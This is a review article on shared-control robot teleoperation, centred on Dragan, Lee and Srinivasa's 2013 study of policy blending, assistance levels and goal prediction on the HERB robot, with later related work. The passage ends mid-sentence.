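# Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa on robot teleoperation with intelligent and customizable interfaces

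## What the 2013 paper studied and how its interface worked

Teleoperation means steering a robot or other machine from a distance, through an interface such as a joystick, a touch screen or a camera that follows the operator's body. Engineers were using it by the early 1960s to handle radioactive material, and it has since spread to surgery, military reconnaissance and care at home. Many teleoperated machines can also do parts of a task on their own. Roboticists call it shared autonomy when the user's commands and the robot's own decisions together determine what the robot does.

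In *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (2013), Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee asked how a robot should help the person steering it, and what that person should be able to change about the interface. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, and Kenton Lee at the University of Pennsylvania. They ran small user studies on the separate parts of an interface for a two-armed robot. They considered the difficulties they ran into their main contribution, ahead of showing that such interfaces can be useful.

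### Why steering a robot is hard

Their running example is a person clearing a dining table by controlling a robot. The person stands in front of a camera and stretches out an arm, and the robot stretches out its own. Ideally, a rough reaching motion would make the robot grasp a bottle, and a rough motion to the side would make it drop the bottle in a bin.

The user ends up "constantly correcting motion, stopping, restarting, and bumping into the table or objects". Dragan and colleagues attribute this to the user working through an interface instead of physically doing the task, and controlling a body whose joints and proportions may be very different from a human's. The user also lacks exact touch and proprioception, the sense of where one's own limbs are without looking. The task itself may also demand dexterity.

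The experiments used HERB, which Srinivasa, Berenson and colleagues (2012), in *HERB 2.0*, describe as a machine for useful work in homes, built at Carnegie Mellon's Personal Robotics Lab. It has two arms on a wheeled Segway base. Each arm has seven joints: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three at the wrist. This is roughly the layout of a human arm, which makes HERB about as favourable a robot as one could hope for when copying a person's arm movements. But HERB's joint limits and the lengths and proportions of its arm segments differ from a person's, so the same joint angles put its hand in a different place from the user's. Grasping an object far to HERB's left, near its joint limits, is particularly awkward.

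The user steered HERB with arm movements, without wearing or holding any device. A Kinect, a depth-sensing camera made for video games, recorded the user, and a software package called OpenNI turned the camera's images into a moving skeleton that the program used to measure the angles of the user's arm.

Srinivasa and colleagues describe how HERB's general software let a teleoperator's commands override the programs that pursued the robot's own goals, but not the safety limits on force and joint speed. The 2013 interface replaces that priority rule with a mixture of the operator's commands and the program's own, which it recomputes at every time step.

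### The loop, step by step

The cycle starts with the user's pose, X. A retargeting function (spelled "retargetting" in the paper) turns X into a robot configuration, U. The simplest such function for HERB copies the user's shoulder and elbow angles to the robot's shoulder and elbow. Other functions could add an offset or treat one part of the user's reach differently from another. Without assistance, the robot would carry out U unchanged.

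With assistance, the program also computes P, the action it predicts the user wants. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, split this prediction into two steps. The program first uses the user's movements so far to pick the most probable goal among those it has found in the scene, such as the bottle or the box on the table. It then computes the next action towards that goal from the robot's current position. In the assistance experiment on HERB, the program chose the shortest motion, measured in joint angles.

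U and P will usually disagree, and the program settles the disagreement with a weighted average:

robot action = (1 − α)U + αP

The weight α, which the authors call arbitration, ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the robot gives no help, and at 1 it follows its own plan entirely. The overall method is called policy blending, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

If the user's retargeted pose puts a joint at 40° and the robot's plan puts it at 60°, then with α = 0.25 the joint goes to 0.75 × 40° + 0.25 × 60° = 45°, which is closer to the user's command. With α = 0.9 it goes to 0.1 × 40° + 0.9 × 60° = 58°, which is closer to the robot's plan.

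If the user was aiming for 60°, the larger weight is better, because the robot makes up nearly all of the user's shortfall. But the same arithmetic applies when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the user wants 60° and the retargeted pose is again at 40°, but the program has picked the wrong object and plans for 20°. Now α = 0.25 gives 35° and α = 0.9 gives 22°. To force the joint to 60° against that plan, the user would have to push U to about 73° in the first case, which is tiresome but possible. In the second case, U would have to reach 420°, more than a full turn.

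Even then, the user can influence the robot, because the program also uses U to predict the goal. When the user's input moves clearly towards the other object, the program can change its guess, and P changes with it. A person's movement therefore affects the robot directly through the term (1 − α)U and indirectly by altering P. At high α, nearly all of the user's influence comes through the prediction, so much of the design depends on guessing the goal well.

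Each time the robot moves, the user sees where it went and adjusts, the camera reads a new pose, and the program computes U, P and α again.

The value of α can depend on almost anything: the distance to the goal, the distance to the nearest obstacle, even a switch in the user's hand. Dragan and Srinivasa's two-page report from March 2012, *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, describes earlier designs by how they set α, which gives researchers a way to compare them. If a robot always controls the orientation of a cylinder while the user pushes it into a socket, α is 1 for that aspect of the motion throughout. If a robot finishes the grasp by itself once the hand is close enough, α jumps at that point. In other designs, α grows with the probability of the predicted intent, up to a limit below full control.

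*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the formula, blending a person's commands with the output of a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. The model's output serves as P.

### What "intelligent" and "customizable" mean

The paper's title uses "intelligent" and "customizable" in narrower senses than usual. The interface is intelligent in that it uses the robot's ability to act by itself to predict the user's goal, plan how to reach it, and work that plan into the user's motion. It is customizable only in that users can change the retargeting function. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa compare the two properties to ideas from research on intelligent user interfaces, where software builds a model of its user and adapts to personal taste.

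Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) argue in *Online Customization of Teleoperation Interfaces* that users should be able to change the mapping between their poses and the robot's, because the right mapping depends on the robot's body, the user's preferences and the task. Pressing the buttons of a microwave, for example, takes more finesse than waving hello. In their method, the user pauses the robot and gives it an example of a human pose and the robot pose that should go with it, and the mapping changes immediately.

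Users could also change their own movements. In one of the 2013 studies, the experimenters taught them to exaggerate their reach to the left or right so that the program could identify sooner which of two objects they meant. The paper's term for such movement is intent-expressive input.

Users could not change the amount of help, which the experimenters set through two modes. In the timid mode, the robot helped more as it neared the predicted object but never took over completely. In the aggressive mode, it took over once a measure of confidence passed a threshold. Each participant tried both and rated which was better. A preference between two preset modes is weaker evidence than a record of what people choose when they control the level themselves. Dragan and colleagues mention a user-operated switch as one possible basis for α, but they did not test one. They proposed that the robot should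 adapt the level to the situation and the type of user.

### Where the parts came from

Much of the 2013 paper had appeared before. The part on arbitration is based on *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), which they presented that July at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Sydney. The two-page report from March had already given the main results, with the same eight participants and timing figures, so all these numbers come from one experiment. The part on customization comes from *Online Customization*, which they presented in September 2012 at RO-MAN, a conference on communication between robots and people. This part also repeats that paper's experiment, which had six users.

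The study of intent-expressive input was new. The authors had hypothesized in 2012 that a robot could train its user by showing what it was predicting, and in the journal paper they tested this with four people on HERB and four more on a simulated robot. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), a companion article also published in June 2013, covers prediction and arbitration but not customization.

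The paper's opening diagram joins customized retargeting and assistance in a single loop, but none of the reported experiments combined the two. The participants who compared timid and aggressive help had not customized their mapping, and those who did customize it then grasped a bottle without help from the robot. In the study of intent-expressive input, the program predicted goals and the experimenters scored the predictions, but again nobody had changed the mapping. This gap matters because the prediction depends on U, which depends on the mapping. Dragan and colleagues warn that a counter-intuitive mapping can make the robot predict the user's goal incorrectly. The experiments did not test whether a user's customized mapping would make the prediction better or worse.

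Copies of the paper are easy to misdate. The PDF has a placeholder header, "Vol. 1, No. 1, 2011, Pages 1-16", although the article is 25 pages long, and a repository cover sheet gives January 2013. Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute lists the paper in the *Journal of Human-Robot Interaction*, volume 2, number 2, June 2013, pages 33 to 57, which matches the PDF's length. The computer science bibliography dblp gives the same issue and pages in its contents list for volume 2.

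### What the authors concluded

Dragan and colleagues make three main observations. Assistance can greatly improve teleoperation, but the right amount depends on the context, including how reliable the robot's prediction is. Users can move in ways that make their goal easier to predict, though a robot whose body differs from theirs can make this harder. Customizing the mapping is important, but the method must still work when users give poor examples.

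They use Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office, as a warning. Clippy offered help regardless of the situation, and many users found it irritating. The comparison best fits the first observation, because Clippy's fault was in when it helped, which corresponds to a fault in α in the formula. Mistakes matter more with a robot arm, since a user can ignore a paperclip but has to fight an arm that is heading for the wrong object.

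Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa say their "most baffling observation" is that getting a robot to do a task with a user's help can be, in many ways, harder than getting it to do the same task alone. Unlike a robot working alone, one working with a user has to guess what the person wants and make its own motion easy to read. It also has to cope with differences between users, some of whom moved HERB one joint at a time instead of reaching naturally. The robot's help also changes the behaviour that the program is trying to interpret. When the robot is right and α is high, the user has little reason to keep giving careful input, which makes the next prediction worse. The researchers offer this observation as a judgement from experience. They did not time HERB doing the same grasps by itself, so their experiments cannot show how much harder the shared task is.

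## How strongly the robot should help

By 2012, researchers had compared levels of robot help and disagreed about how much was best. In *Effect of virtual fixture compliance on human-machine cooperative manipulation*, Marayong, Bettini and Okamura (2002) had people use Johns Hopkins University's Steady Hand robot to follow a curve, reach a target off the curve and avoid an object. The software guidance ranged from none to complete. Dragan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that tasks go faster with more autonomous help. In *Assisted Teleoperation Strategies for Aggressively Controlling a Robot Arm with 2D Input*, You and Hauser (2011) asked 22 novices to steer a simulated robot arm through clutter with a computer mouse. A motion planner, a program that works out a collision-free path by itself, completed the tasks twice as fast as any other method and earned high ratings.

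In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues tested a wheelchair-mounted arm with a small group of people with spinal cord injuries. According to Dragan and colleagues, these users preferred manual control, although it took more mental effort.

The studies are hard to compare because the users, robots and tasks all differed. Their findings were also less one-sided than the contrast suggests. Marayong and colleagues developed an algorithm that chose how much guidance to give by balancing time against accuracy for the task. Participants in You and Hauser's study felt noticeably less in control when the software avoided obstacles for them. Dragan and colleagues suspected that the best amount of help varies, because people might welcome the robot taking over when the task is hard but dislike it when the robot has picked the wrong object.

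### Timid and aggressive help

Both of the levels they tested depended on a number they called confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa give the formula in their two-page report of March 2012:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance from the user's arm pose to the object the robot has predicted, and D is the distance at which the confidence c falls to zero. The confidence is 0.5 when d is half of D and 1 at the object itself.

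The timid mode raises α, the weight on the robot's plan, with the robot's confidence c, up to a ceiling below 1. The aggressive mode gives the robot full control once c passes a threshold. Suppose the timid mode sets α equal to c up to a ceiling of 0.6, the aggressive threshold is 0.3, and D, the distance at which c falls to 0, is 100 cm. At 60 cm from the predicted object, c is 0.4, so the timid robot gives its own plan a weight of 0.4, while the aggressive robot is already in full control. At 10 cm, c is 0.9, but the timid robot's weight is capped at 0.6.

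### The experiment with eight users

Eight students aged 18 to 28 steered HERB to grasp an object from a table. All of them had experience with robots or video games, but not with this interface. The robot always had two objects within reach, and the experimenters named the farther one as the goal. For an easy task, they put the goal where the user could reach it comfortably, and for a hard task, they put it at the limit of what the interface allowed.

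Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa made the prediction right by telling the robot the goal. For wrong predictions, they used a predictor that picks whichever object is closest to the user's arm pose. The robot therefore headed for the wrong object until the user corrected it by moving their arm closer to the right one.

Each participant did every combination of easy or hard task, right or wrong prediction, and timid or aggressive help once, making 64 trials across all participants. Beforehand, each practised a simple pickup three times without help, and the experimenters used the completion times to correct for differences in skill. They balanced the order of tasks and modes, and asked participants to rate their preference between the two modes for each task on a seven-point scale.

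Trials took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and trials in which the robot predicted the wrong goal took 30.1 seconds longer than those in which it predicted the right one. Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower than timid help on average, but the robot was wrong in half the trials by design. All three differences were statistically significant. The interaction between aggressiveness and correctness was also significant, so the effect of aggressive help depended on whether the robot had the right goal.

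| Task and prediction | Faster mode | Preferred mode |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, right | About equal | Evenly split |
| Hard, right | Aggressive, for every user | Aggressive |
| Easy, wrong | Timid | Timid |
| Hard, wrong | Timid | Timid |

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa had also expected task difficulty to alter this pattern. The test for an interaction among all three factors gave p = .11, which they call "marginally significant" although it is above the .05 threshold they had set. They expected a larger group of users to strengthen the effect.

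In the March 2012 report, Dragan and Srinivasa argue that the seemingly conflicting results of You and Hauser and of Kim and colleagues are consistent because the two studies' tasks differed in difficulty. This is plausible, since all eight users were faster with aggressive help on the hard task when the prediction was right, which is unlikely to be luck. But the explanation requires that difficulty change how much a takeover helps, and the three-way test left that open. The comparison was also only between timid and aggressive help, so it could not test whether users would prefer manual control, as Kim and colleagues' users had.

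### How often the robot can afford to be wrong

Dragan and colleagues estimate that aggressive help is faster overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. A little algebra shows what this implies. Let s be the time an aggressive takeover saves when the prediction is right, l the time it loses when the prediction is wrong, and p the share of wrong predictions. The average saving is then

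(1 − p)s − pl

which is zero when p = s/(s + l). Setting p to 0.16 gives l/s = 0.84/0.16, or 5.25. One wrong takeover therefore cancels the time saved by about five right ones.

The 19.4-second average difference gives a rough estimate of the actual times. With right and wrong predictions equally common, aggressive help is slower by (l − s)/2. If that equals 19.4 seconds and l is 5.25 times s, a right takeover saved about 9 seconds and a wrong one lost about 48. The same averages imply that a wrong prediction added only a second or two to a trial with timid help but nearly a minute with aggressive help. These rough figures come from eight people and assume that the 16% comes from the same averages as the main results.

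The break-even rate would also vary by task. On easy tasks the two modes were about equally fast when the robot was right, so s was close to zero and almost any error rate would make takeovers slower on average. On hard tasks s was larger, so the robot could be wrong more often before takeovers lost time overall. The loss l depends on the situation. In this experiment users could eventually redirect the robot, and l was measured in seconds. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that a user knows to be more careful near a glass of water than near a box of tissues. Knocking over the glass does damage that a measurement of time leaves out, so the acceptable error rate should be lower there.

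### What users preferred

Users' preferences mostly followed the timings, with a correlation of .66, but some users felt more strongly than the time difference would suggest. When the task was hard and the robot's prediction was wrong, some strongly preferred timid help even though it saved them less time than it saved others. Some strongly preferred aggressive help on hard tasks when the prediction was right, even though it saved them little time, and said they appreciated its precision.

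The even split on easy tasks when the robot predicted correctly is more informative, because the two modes were almost equally fast there. Some users chose timid help, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Dragan and colleagues report that these users still admitted aggressive help was more helpful. In the printed sentence, these users "preferred the aggressive mode", but this must be a slip for "timid", because the sentence makes no sense otherwise and the next one contrasts them with users who preferred the aggressive mode.

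In aggressive mode, some users followed the robot's motion with their own arm without realising that they were not in control. They thought the robot's movements closely matched their intentions. Users' reports of feeling in control are therefore weak evidence that they are in control, at least while the robot is doing what they want.

Users told Dragan and Srinivasa that they no longer trusted the aggressive mode after seeing the robot make a mistake, and that they could not tell from its motion whether its prediction was right. The 2013 paper reports one comment that help is welcome when people can see that the robot has predicted correctly. Every participant experienced both right and wrong predictions, so an earlier error may have lowered someone's opinion of aggressive help on a later task where it worked. This could explain some of the preference for timid help on easy tasks.

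### Does the evidence support using confidence?

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa conclude that the robot should help less when its prediction is uncertain and more when the task is hard, and that it should take the user's skill and preferences into account.

The experiment supports the part about confidence only indirectly. The experimenters varied whether the prediction was right, but the robot measured confidence with the same distance formula in both modes. They did not test a constant α, so the results cannot show that a rule that uses confidence beats one that doesn't.

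The distance formula for the robot's confidence was also a poor guide to whether its prediction was correct. Suppose D is 100 cm and the user, who wants the box, has an arm pose 30 cm from the bottle and 60 cm from the box. The robot's confidence is 0.7 in the wrong condition, where it predicts the bottle, but only 0.4 in the right condition, where it takes the box as the goal. Whenever the user's arm was closer to the wrong object, the robot was more confident in the wrong condition than in the right one. The aggressive mode would then take over sooner in the cases where it did harm, which may account for part of the large time loss.

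The study does show that the value of a takeover depends heavily on whether the prediction is right. A robot cannot observe this directly, so it needs an estimate, and its confidence is useful to the extent that it reflects how likely the prediction is to be right. If that confidence were a reliable probability, the 16% figure would mean that, in tasks like these, the robot should take over when its prediction is at least 84% likely to be right.

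The evidence on differences between users is weaker. The researchers measured skill to correct for it but did not test whether the robot should help less skilled users more. The split in preferences comes from eight people. Gopinath, Jain and Argall later let users adjust the assistance themselves in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (2016).

### When averaging is the problem

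A different objection is that the blending formula fails in some situations whatever the value of α. Trautman (2015) points out in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe.

Suppose a wheelchair is approaching an obstacle. The user steers to pass 1 metre to the right of its centre, and the planner chooses to pass 1 metre to the left. If the planner's choice has weight α, the blended path passes 1 − 2α metres to the right. If the obstacle extends 0.6 metres to each side, any α between 0.2 and 0.8 steers the wheelchair into it. A smaller α avoids the crash but gives almost no help, while a larger one overrides a user whose choice was safe. *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock* (Trautman, 2017) describes the options in such a case as freezing in place or colliding. Trautman's *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*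 (2016) collects various failures of this kind.

His alternative is to keep several possible paths, each with a probability, and choose the one that best combines safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. In the wheelchair example, the planner's second-best path also goes right, close to the user's, so the planner would take that one.

Linear blending turns out to be a special case of this method. It appears when the program takes the user's current input as certain and treats the robot's options as a single bell curve around one best plan. In the notation of the 2013 paper, the weight is then

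α = γ/(γ + σ)

where σ is the variance of the robot's plan and γ sets how far the robot may depart from the user's input. With γ = 1 and σ = 3, α is 0.25. When the robot's plan becomes less certain, σ grows and α falls. Trautman's mathematics therefore agrees with Dragan and colleagues that an unsure robot should help less, provided there is only one good way to proceed. His proof that blending is suboptimal applies when the user or the robot has several.

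Trautman also objects that methods like Dragan and Srinivasa's use the same evidence twice, since the user's input U helps determine the robot's plan and is then averaged with that plan. This criticism is fair if α is supposed to be a statistically optimal weight. But U's influence on the prediction also lets a user redirect a robot that has taken over, so a designer would not want to remove it.

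Trautman acknowledges that the 2015 paper had no experiments. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues then tested a practical version in a wheelchair simulator, in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*. They analysed data from ten able-bodied participants, who drove with a joystick, a set of head switches and a mouth-operated sip-and-puff switch. With the sip-and-puff switch, participants had an average of 29 collisions without help, 9.4 with linear blending and 5.4 with the probabilistic method. With the head switches, the averages were 8.6, 1.3 and 2.2, so linear blending did slightly better. Neither kind of help significantly improved driving with the joystick. Ezeh and colleagues judged the two methods similar overall.

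One reason may be that their linear blend gave the planner a very high degree of control near obstacles, which kept α away from the middle values, where averaging is most dangerous. Trautman's objection is mathematically correct, but this experiment suggests that a well-chosen α can avoid much of the practical harm, though the planner then overrides the user.

### Newer systems

Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, built a navigation controller that considers several routes at once, as Trautman recommends, and adjusts how much it helps according to uncertainty. A neural network predicts the routes a user might take, and the controller combines each one with the user's current command. It then picks the most probable action sequence that avoids a collision.

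Within each route, the program still computes a weighted average of the user's command and the network's prediction. In one dimension, the command gets the weight V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the prediction and N is the noise that the designers assume in the input device. If the network is unsure, V is large and the user has more influence. Assuming a noisier device shifts the weight towards the prediction. Averaging is less risky here because the program has already matched the route to the command, and a separate step checks for collisions.

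Twenty-six novices steered a simulated robot with a keyboard, in 20 trials per method. With the new controller, they reached the goal in 97.3% of trials and had no collisions. Without help, they reached it in 94.6% of trials and had collisions in 5.4%. Nineteen participants preferred the new controller to both direct control and an older method based on hindsight optimization, a 2015 approach. Some found the older method "too aggressive".

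In the remaining 2.7% of trials, the robot did not reach the goal. In the failures that Song and colleagues examined, the controller had overridden the user's choice of route or become overconfident about a wrong goal and trapped the robot near it. They attribute these failures to training the controller on paths from a planning program instead of from users. Measuring uncertainty did not prevent confident mistakes, although they were rare. The experiment did not compare the controller with a simple linear blend, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping several routes open.

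Help made a much bigger difference in a separate test where two monkeys steered the simulated robot through brain implants, whose noisy signal made control difficult. They succeeded in 71.5% of trials with the controller's help and 42.0% without it. The tasks differed, so the two experiments are not directly comparable, but the result fits the idea that users gain most from help when they struggle to carry out their intentions.

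In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) also use the 2013 formula to train robots to work alone, applying it when a person steps in to correct a robot's mistake. The usual method, HG-DAgger, gives the person full control during the correction. BlenDAgger blends the person's command with the robot's own action and then trains the robot on the result. It does not predict a goal. The program lowers α when the two actions disagree, when the situation is unlike the robot's training data, or when the person pushes harder on the controls.

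Robots trained this way with corrections from experienced demonstrators later put a can in a cupboard by themselves in 70% of attempts, compared with 40% for HG-DAgger. They scooped almonds into a bag in 50% of attempts, compared with 15%. Each percentage comes from 20 attempts. In a study with 14 novices, blending made data collection faster, but the researchers found no difference in workload or in how willing people were to intervene.

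Smith and colleagues also compared an adaptive α with a constant one, a comparison missing in 2013. On a simulated coffee-making task, after three rounds of corrections, the trained robot succeeded in 27% of attempts with the full rule, 16% when the rule ignored the robot's uncertainty, 15% with α fixed at 0.5, and 5% with HG-DAgger. Most of these variants had only one training run. The researchers conclude that blending itself matters more for success than the exact rule.

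The adaptive rule had a clearer benefit for the person at the controls. With α fixed at 0.5, the robot's motion took a median of 1.15 seconds to come close to what the person commanded. With the adaptive rule it took 0.20 seconds, close to the 0.15 seconds under full manual control.

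## How the robot guesses the goal, and how users can make it clearer

A robot's help is only as good as its guess about the user's goal. In the experiment with timid and aggressive help, the program used a deliberately crude rule and picked the object nearest to the user's arm pose. Dragan and Srinivasa had developed a better predictor in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, and the 2013 paper uses it to study how users can make their goals clearer. The predictor assumes that people move fairly efficiently, so if the user's current position would be a long detour on the way to an object, the user probably doesn't want that object.

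### Scoring a goal by the detour

Let S be the pose where the user started, U the pose the user has reached, and G a possible goal. The program gives each goal the score

P(G) · exp[C*(S→G) − C(S→U) − C*(U→G)]

P(G) is how likely the goal was before the user moved. C(S→U) is the cost of the path taken so far, and C* is the lowest cost of any path between two points. The expression in brackets is minus the excess cost, which is how much the cost of the path so far plus the best remaining path exceeds that of the best direct path. The program picks the goal with the highest score. Dividing each score by the total turns the scores into probabilities.

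Suppose the bottle and the box are each 50 cm from the start, and every 10 cm of movement costs one unit. The user has moved 30 cm and is now 25 cm from the bottle and 40 cm from the box. Reaching the bottle this way takes 55 cm, which is 5 cm more than the direct path, an excess cost of 0.5. Reaching the box takes 70 cm, an excess cost of 2.0. If both goals were equally likely at the start, their probabilities are now proportional to exp(−0.5) = 0.61 and exp(−2.0) = 0.14, or about 82% for the bottle and 18% for the box. If prior knowledge shows that the user takes the box four times out of five, the same movement gives the bottle a probability of only 53%.

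Dragan and Srinivasa took the idea from work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues on predicting where pedestrians are going. That method considers every path a person might choose, which a computer can do for a pedestrian on a flat floor but not for an arm with seven joints. If a quadratic function approximates the user's cost well, the calculation reduces to the formula above, which needs only the best paths. The example uses distance as the cost for simplicity, but they found that the sum of squared velocities along the path worked well in practice.

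The predictor assumes that users move efficiently toward the goal, which fits some users better than others. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's users took direct paths, while others moved in one dimension at a time, and some went over obstacles that others went around. A user who raises the arm before reaching sideways gives the predictor little evidence of the goal until the sideways movement begins.

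Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that the program learn each user's own cost function from completed movements. But when an aggressive robot heads for the wrong object, the user fights it, and the recorded path is a poor example of how that person normally reaches. Timid help avoids this problem but is too weak for hard tasks. Dragan and Srinivasa suggested that the program could discard examples in which its prediction had failed.

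### Teaching users to exaggerate

A designer can also keep the predictor unchanged and ask the user for clearer input. Suppose two objects stand 40 cm in front of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. Halfway along a straight line to the left-hand object, the hand is only 4.4 cm closer to that object than to the other, and the formula gives the left-hand object a probability of 61%. If the user's path passes 15 cm further to the left at that point, the difference grows to 13.7 cm and the probability to 80%. The detour adds the same length to the path for both objects, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

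Dragan and colleagues tested whether people could learn to do this. Four novices practised steering HERB and then reached for a named object in six scenarios, each with two objects on the table. They first trained on a simple two-dimensional screen, where they built a path by placing points. After each point, they saw which goal the program would choose and with what probability. They then trained on HERB itself with the same feedback, and repeated the six scenarios without it.

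The researchers scored each movement by averaging the quality of the prediction along the path. A score of −1 meant the program gave the wrong goal a high probability, 0 meant a 50–50 guess, and 1 meant it gave the right goal a high probability. The average rose from 0.19 before training to 0.27 afterwards (p = .002).

This is a small gain. One simple scale with those end points is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the right goal. If the scores use that scale, p rose from about 60% to 64%. Training accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores (η² = .023). The p-value overstates the strength of the evidence, because the test treated 24 before-and-after pairs as independent although they came from only four people.

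All four users had learned to exaggerate on the two-dimensional screen, so Dragan and colleagues suspected that HERB's body was the problem. Users steered its right arm, which made it much harder to exaggerate to the left than to the right. The researchers repeated the study with four new users and a simulated robot that had the same proportions and joints as the user. This time the score rose from 0.21 to 0.42 (η² = .097), a significantly larger gain than on HERB (p = .027).

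On the same rough scale, a score of 0.42 corresponds to a probability of about 71%, which is still below the 84% at which a takeover would have been worthwhile in the assistance experiment. But the score is an average over the whole path, so the probability could be much higher towards the end.

### What caused the improvement

The two robots differed in more than their proportions. One was simulated and the other real, and Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated robot may be easier to steer. Different people also used each robot, and with four in each group, one quick learner could noticeably change a group's results.

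The scores before training were nearly the same, at 0.19 and 0.21, so the simulation didn't make ordinary movements much easier to predict, and the second group didn't start with a clear advantage. But a simulated arm might be easier to move in unusual ways, which would matter only once people tried to exaggerate their movements.

Practice is another possible explanation, since users did the same six scenarios twice and no group repeated them without training. Dragan and colleagues cite the shape of the movements as evidence against this. After training, the average path on HERB bent to the side, much as it had on the screen, whereas practice alone would more likely make paths straighter. This is good evidence that people changed their movements on purpose, but it doesn't show that they needed the training. The researchers told them to make their goal clear and trained them at the same time,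 so the instruction alone might have been enough.

The method also relied on a predictor that people could understand. If the robot swings wide to the left, a human observer would guess that the goal is the left-hand object, and the formula gives the same result. Dragan and colleagues ask what would happen with a less transparent predictor. This is a greater concern with neural networks, because the most informative movement may not be obvious to anyone.

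### How help changes the input

Neither training study measured whether clearer input led to better help. Users have an incentive to make their goal obvious because they have to work against the robot when it guesses wrong, but they lose that incentive once the robot has taken over and is heading for the right object.

Suppose a user who wants the bottle sees the robot moving towards it and relaxes, letting the arm drift towards the box. A predictor that treats this drift as intentional may switch to the box, although the user hasn't changed their mind. Dragan and Srinivasa list this closed loop between prediction and behaviour among the challenges for shared control. The 2013 paper concludes that the predictor should adapt to α, so that the same drift counts for less when the robot has most of the control. The paper also gives the loop as a reason to ask users for clear input. However, asking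 does not restore the incentive to be clear that users lose when the robot helps, and the paper reports no test of whether trained users kept exaggerating their movements once a robot was helping them.

A different loop can arise even if the user's behaviour stays the same, because the robot's own movement can strengthen its guess. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, point out that several predictors, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, use only the starting and current positions. In the example with the bottle and the box, the 30 cm already travelled counts equally against both, so only the remaining distances matter. If the robot now moves its hand 5 cm towards the bottle and about 4 cm further from the box, without any input from the user, the bottle's probability rises from 82% to 92%.

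The danger was smaller with HERB because the camera tracked the user's own arm. But some users moved their arm to follow the aggressive robot without noticing that the robot was in control, so its motion could still affect the evidence about their goal. With a joystick, the only position to measure is that of the robot's hand, which depends partly on the robot's help.

Javdani and colleagues therefore infer the goal from the user's inputs alone. At each moment, the program calculates for each object how likely someone heading for it would be to push the joystick the way the user did, given the robot hand's current position. It multiplies these probabilities over time. Movement that the robot adds is not evidence for any goal, so if the user lets go of the joystick, the robot can keep moving but its estimate of the goal stays the same.

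### Helping before the goal is clear

With policy blending, the robot usually picks the goal it estimates is most likely and helps the user reach it. In Javdani and colleagues' method, the robot instead considers how each possible movement would affect progress towards every goal, and weights each effect by that goal's probability.

Suppose the user's goal is the bottle with a probability of 82% and the box with a probability of 18%. A step forward brings the hand 4 cm closer to both, while a step to the left brings it 3 cm closer to the bottle and 3 cm further from the box. The expected gain is 4 cm from stepping forward and 0.82 × 3 − 0.18 × 3, or about 1.9 cm, from stepping left. The robot can therefore usefully move forward before it has determined which object the user wants. The full method also penalizes movements that depart from the user's command.

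Planning for everything the user might later reveal would take too much computation. Hindsight optimization avoids this by assuming the program will learn the true goal at the next step. As a result, the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage because people would probably find such movements annoying.

They compared the method with blending in a study of ten people with robotics experience who had not used either system. With each system, participants used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup once each. Both systems used the same predictor, so the systems differed in how they helped. Participants finished faster (p = .006) and gave less input (p = .021) with the new method.

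Part of this gain may have come from the new method helping from the start. The blending system measured its confidence by distance and gave no help at the starting position. A blending system that based α on the goal's probability might have reduced the difference.

People did not prefer the new method, although it was faster. Their average rating was 2.90 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), which leans towards blending but was not significantly different from neutral. Participants recognized that the new method was quicker but felt more in control with blending. One said they still didn't like "feeling it has a mind of it's own". Another disliked the new method at first and came to prefer it slightly, so more practice might have changed the ratings.

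The recorded movements suggest why opinions varied. One person who preferred the new method let the robot do most of the moving and pushed the joystick only to correct it. This person never gave any input in one direction, where the robot's help moved towards all three objects. As Dragan and colleagues had warned, the person no longer had a reason to steer carefully. This did not make the prediction much worse, because the person still gave input in directions that distinguished the objects, and the program did not treat a lack of input as evidence.

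People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. In the example that Javdani and colleagues plot, the user would sometimes have opposed the robot even if it had been given the true goal, because it was taking a different route from the one the user wanted.

In a later study of hindsight optimization, by contrast, people who steered a robot arm to pick up food ranked the more autonomous method higher. One likely reason is that steering was harder. In the 2015 study, two joysticks covered all three directions of movement, and the robot turned its hand for the grasp automatically. In the feeding study, people had to spear small pieces of food with a single joystick that controlled only part of the arm's motion at a time. Similarly, people working with HERB welcomed a takeover on hard tasks when the robot had the right goal. Difficulty is the most plausible explanation, but it isn't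 certain, because the robot, the task and the participants all changed between the two studies.

### When the goal is not on the list

All these predictors choose from a list of goals, and the user may want something that isn't on it. The probabilities don't show this, because they always add up to 100%. Excess costs of 0.5 and 2.0 make the bottle 82% likely, but so do excess costs of 20.5 and 22.0, where the user's path makes little sense for either object. Helping towards all the listed goals at once doesn't solve the problem, since the true goal is still left out of the calculation.

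Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, use the size of the excess cost as well as the comparison between goals. For each goal, the program calculates a confidence β, which is roughly

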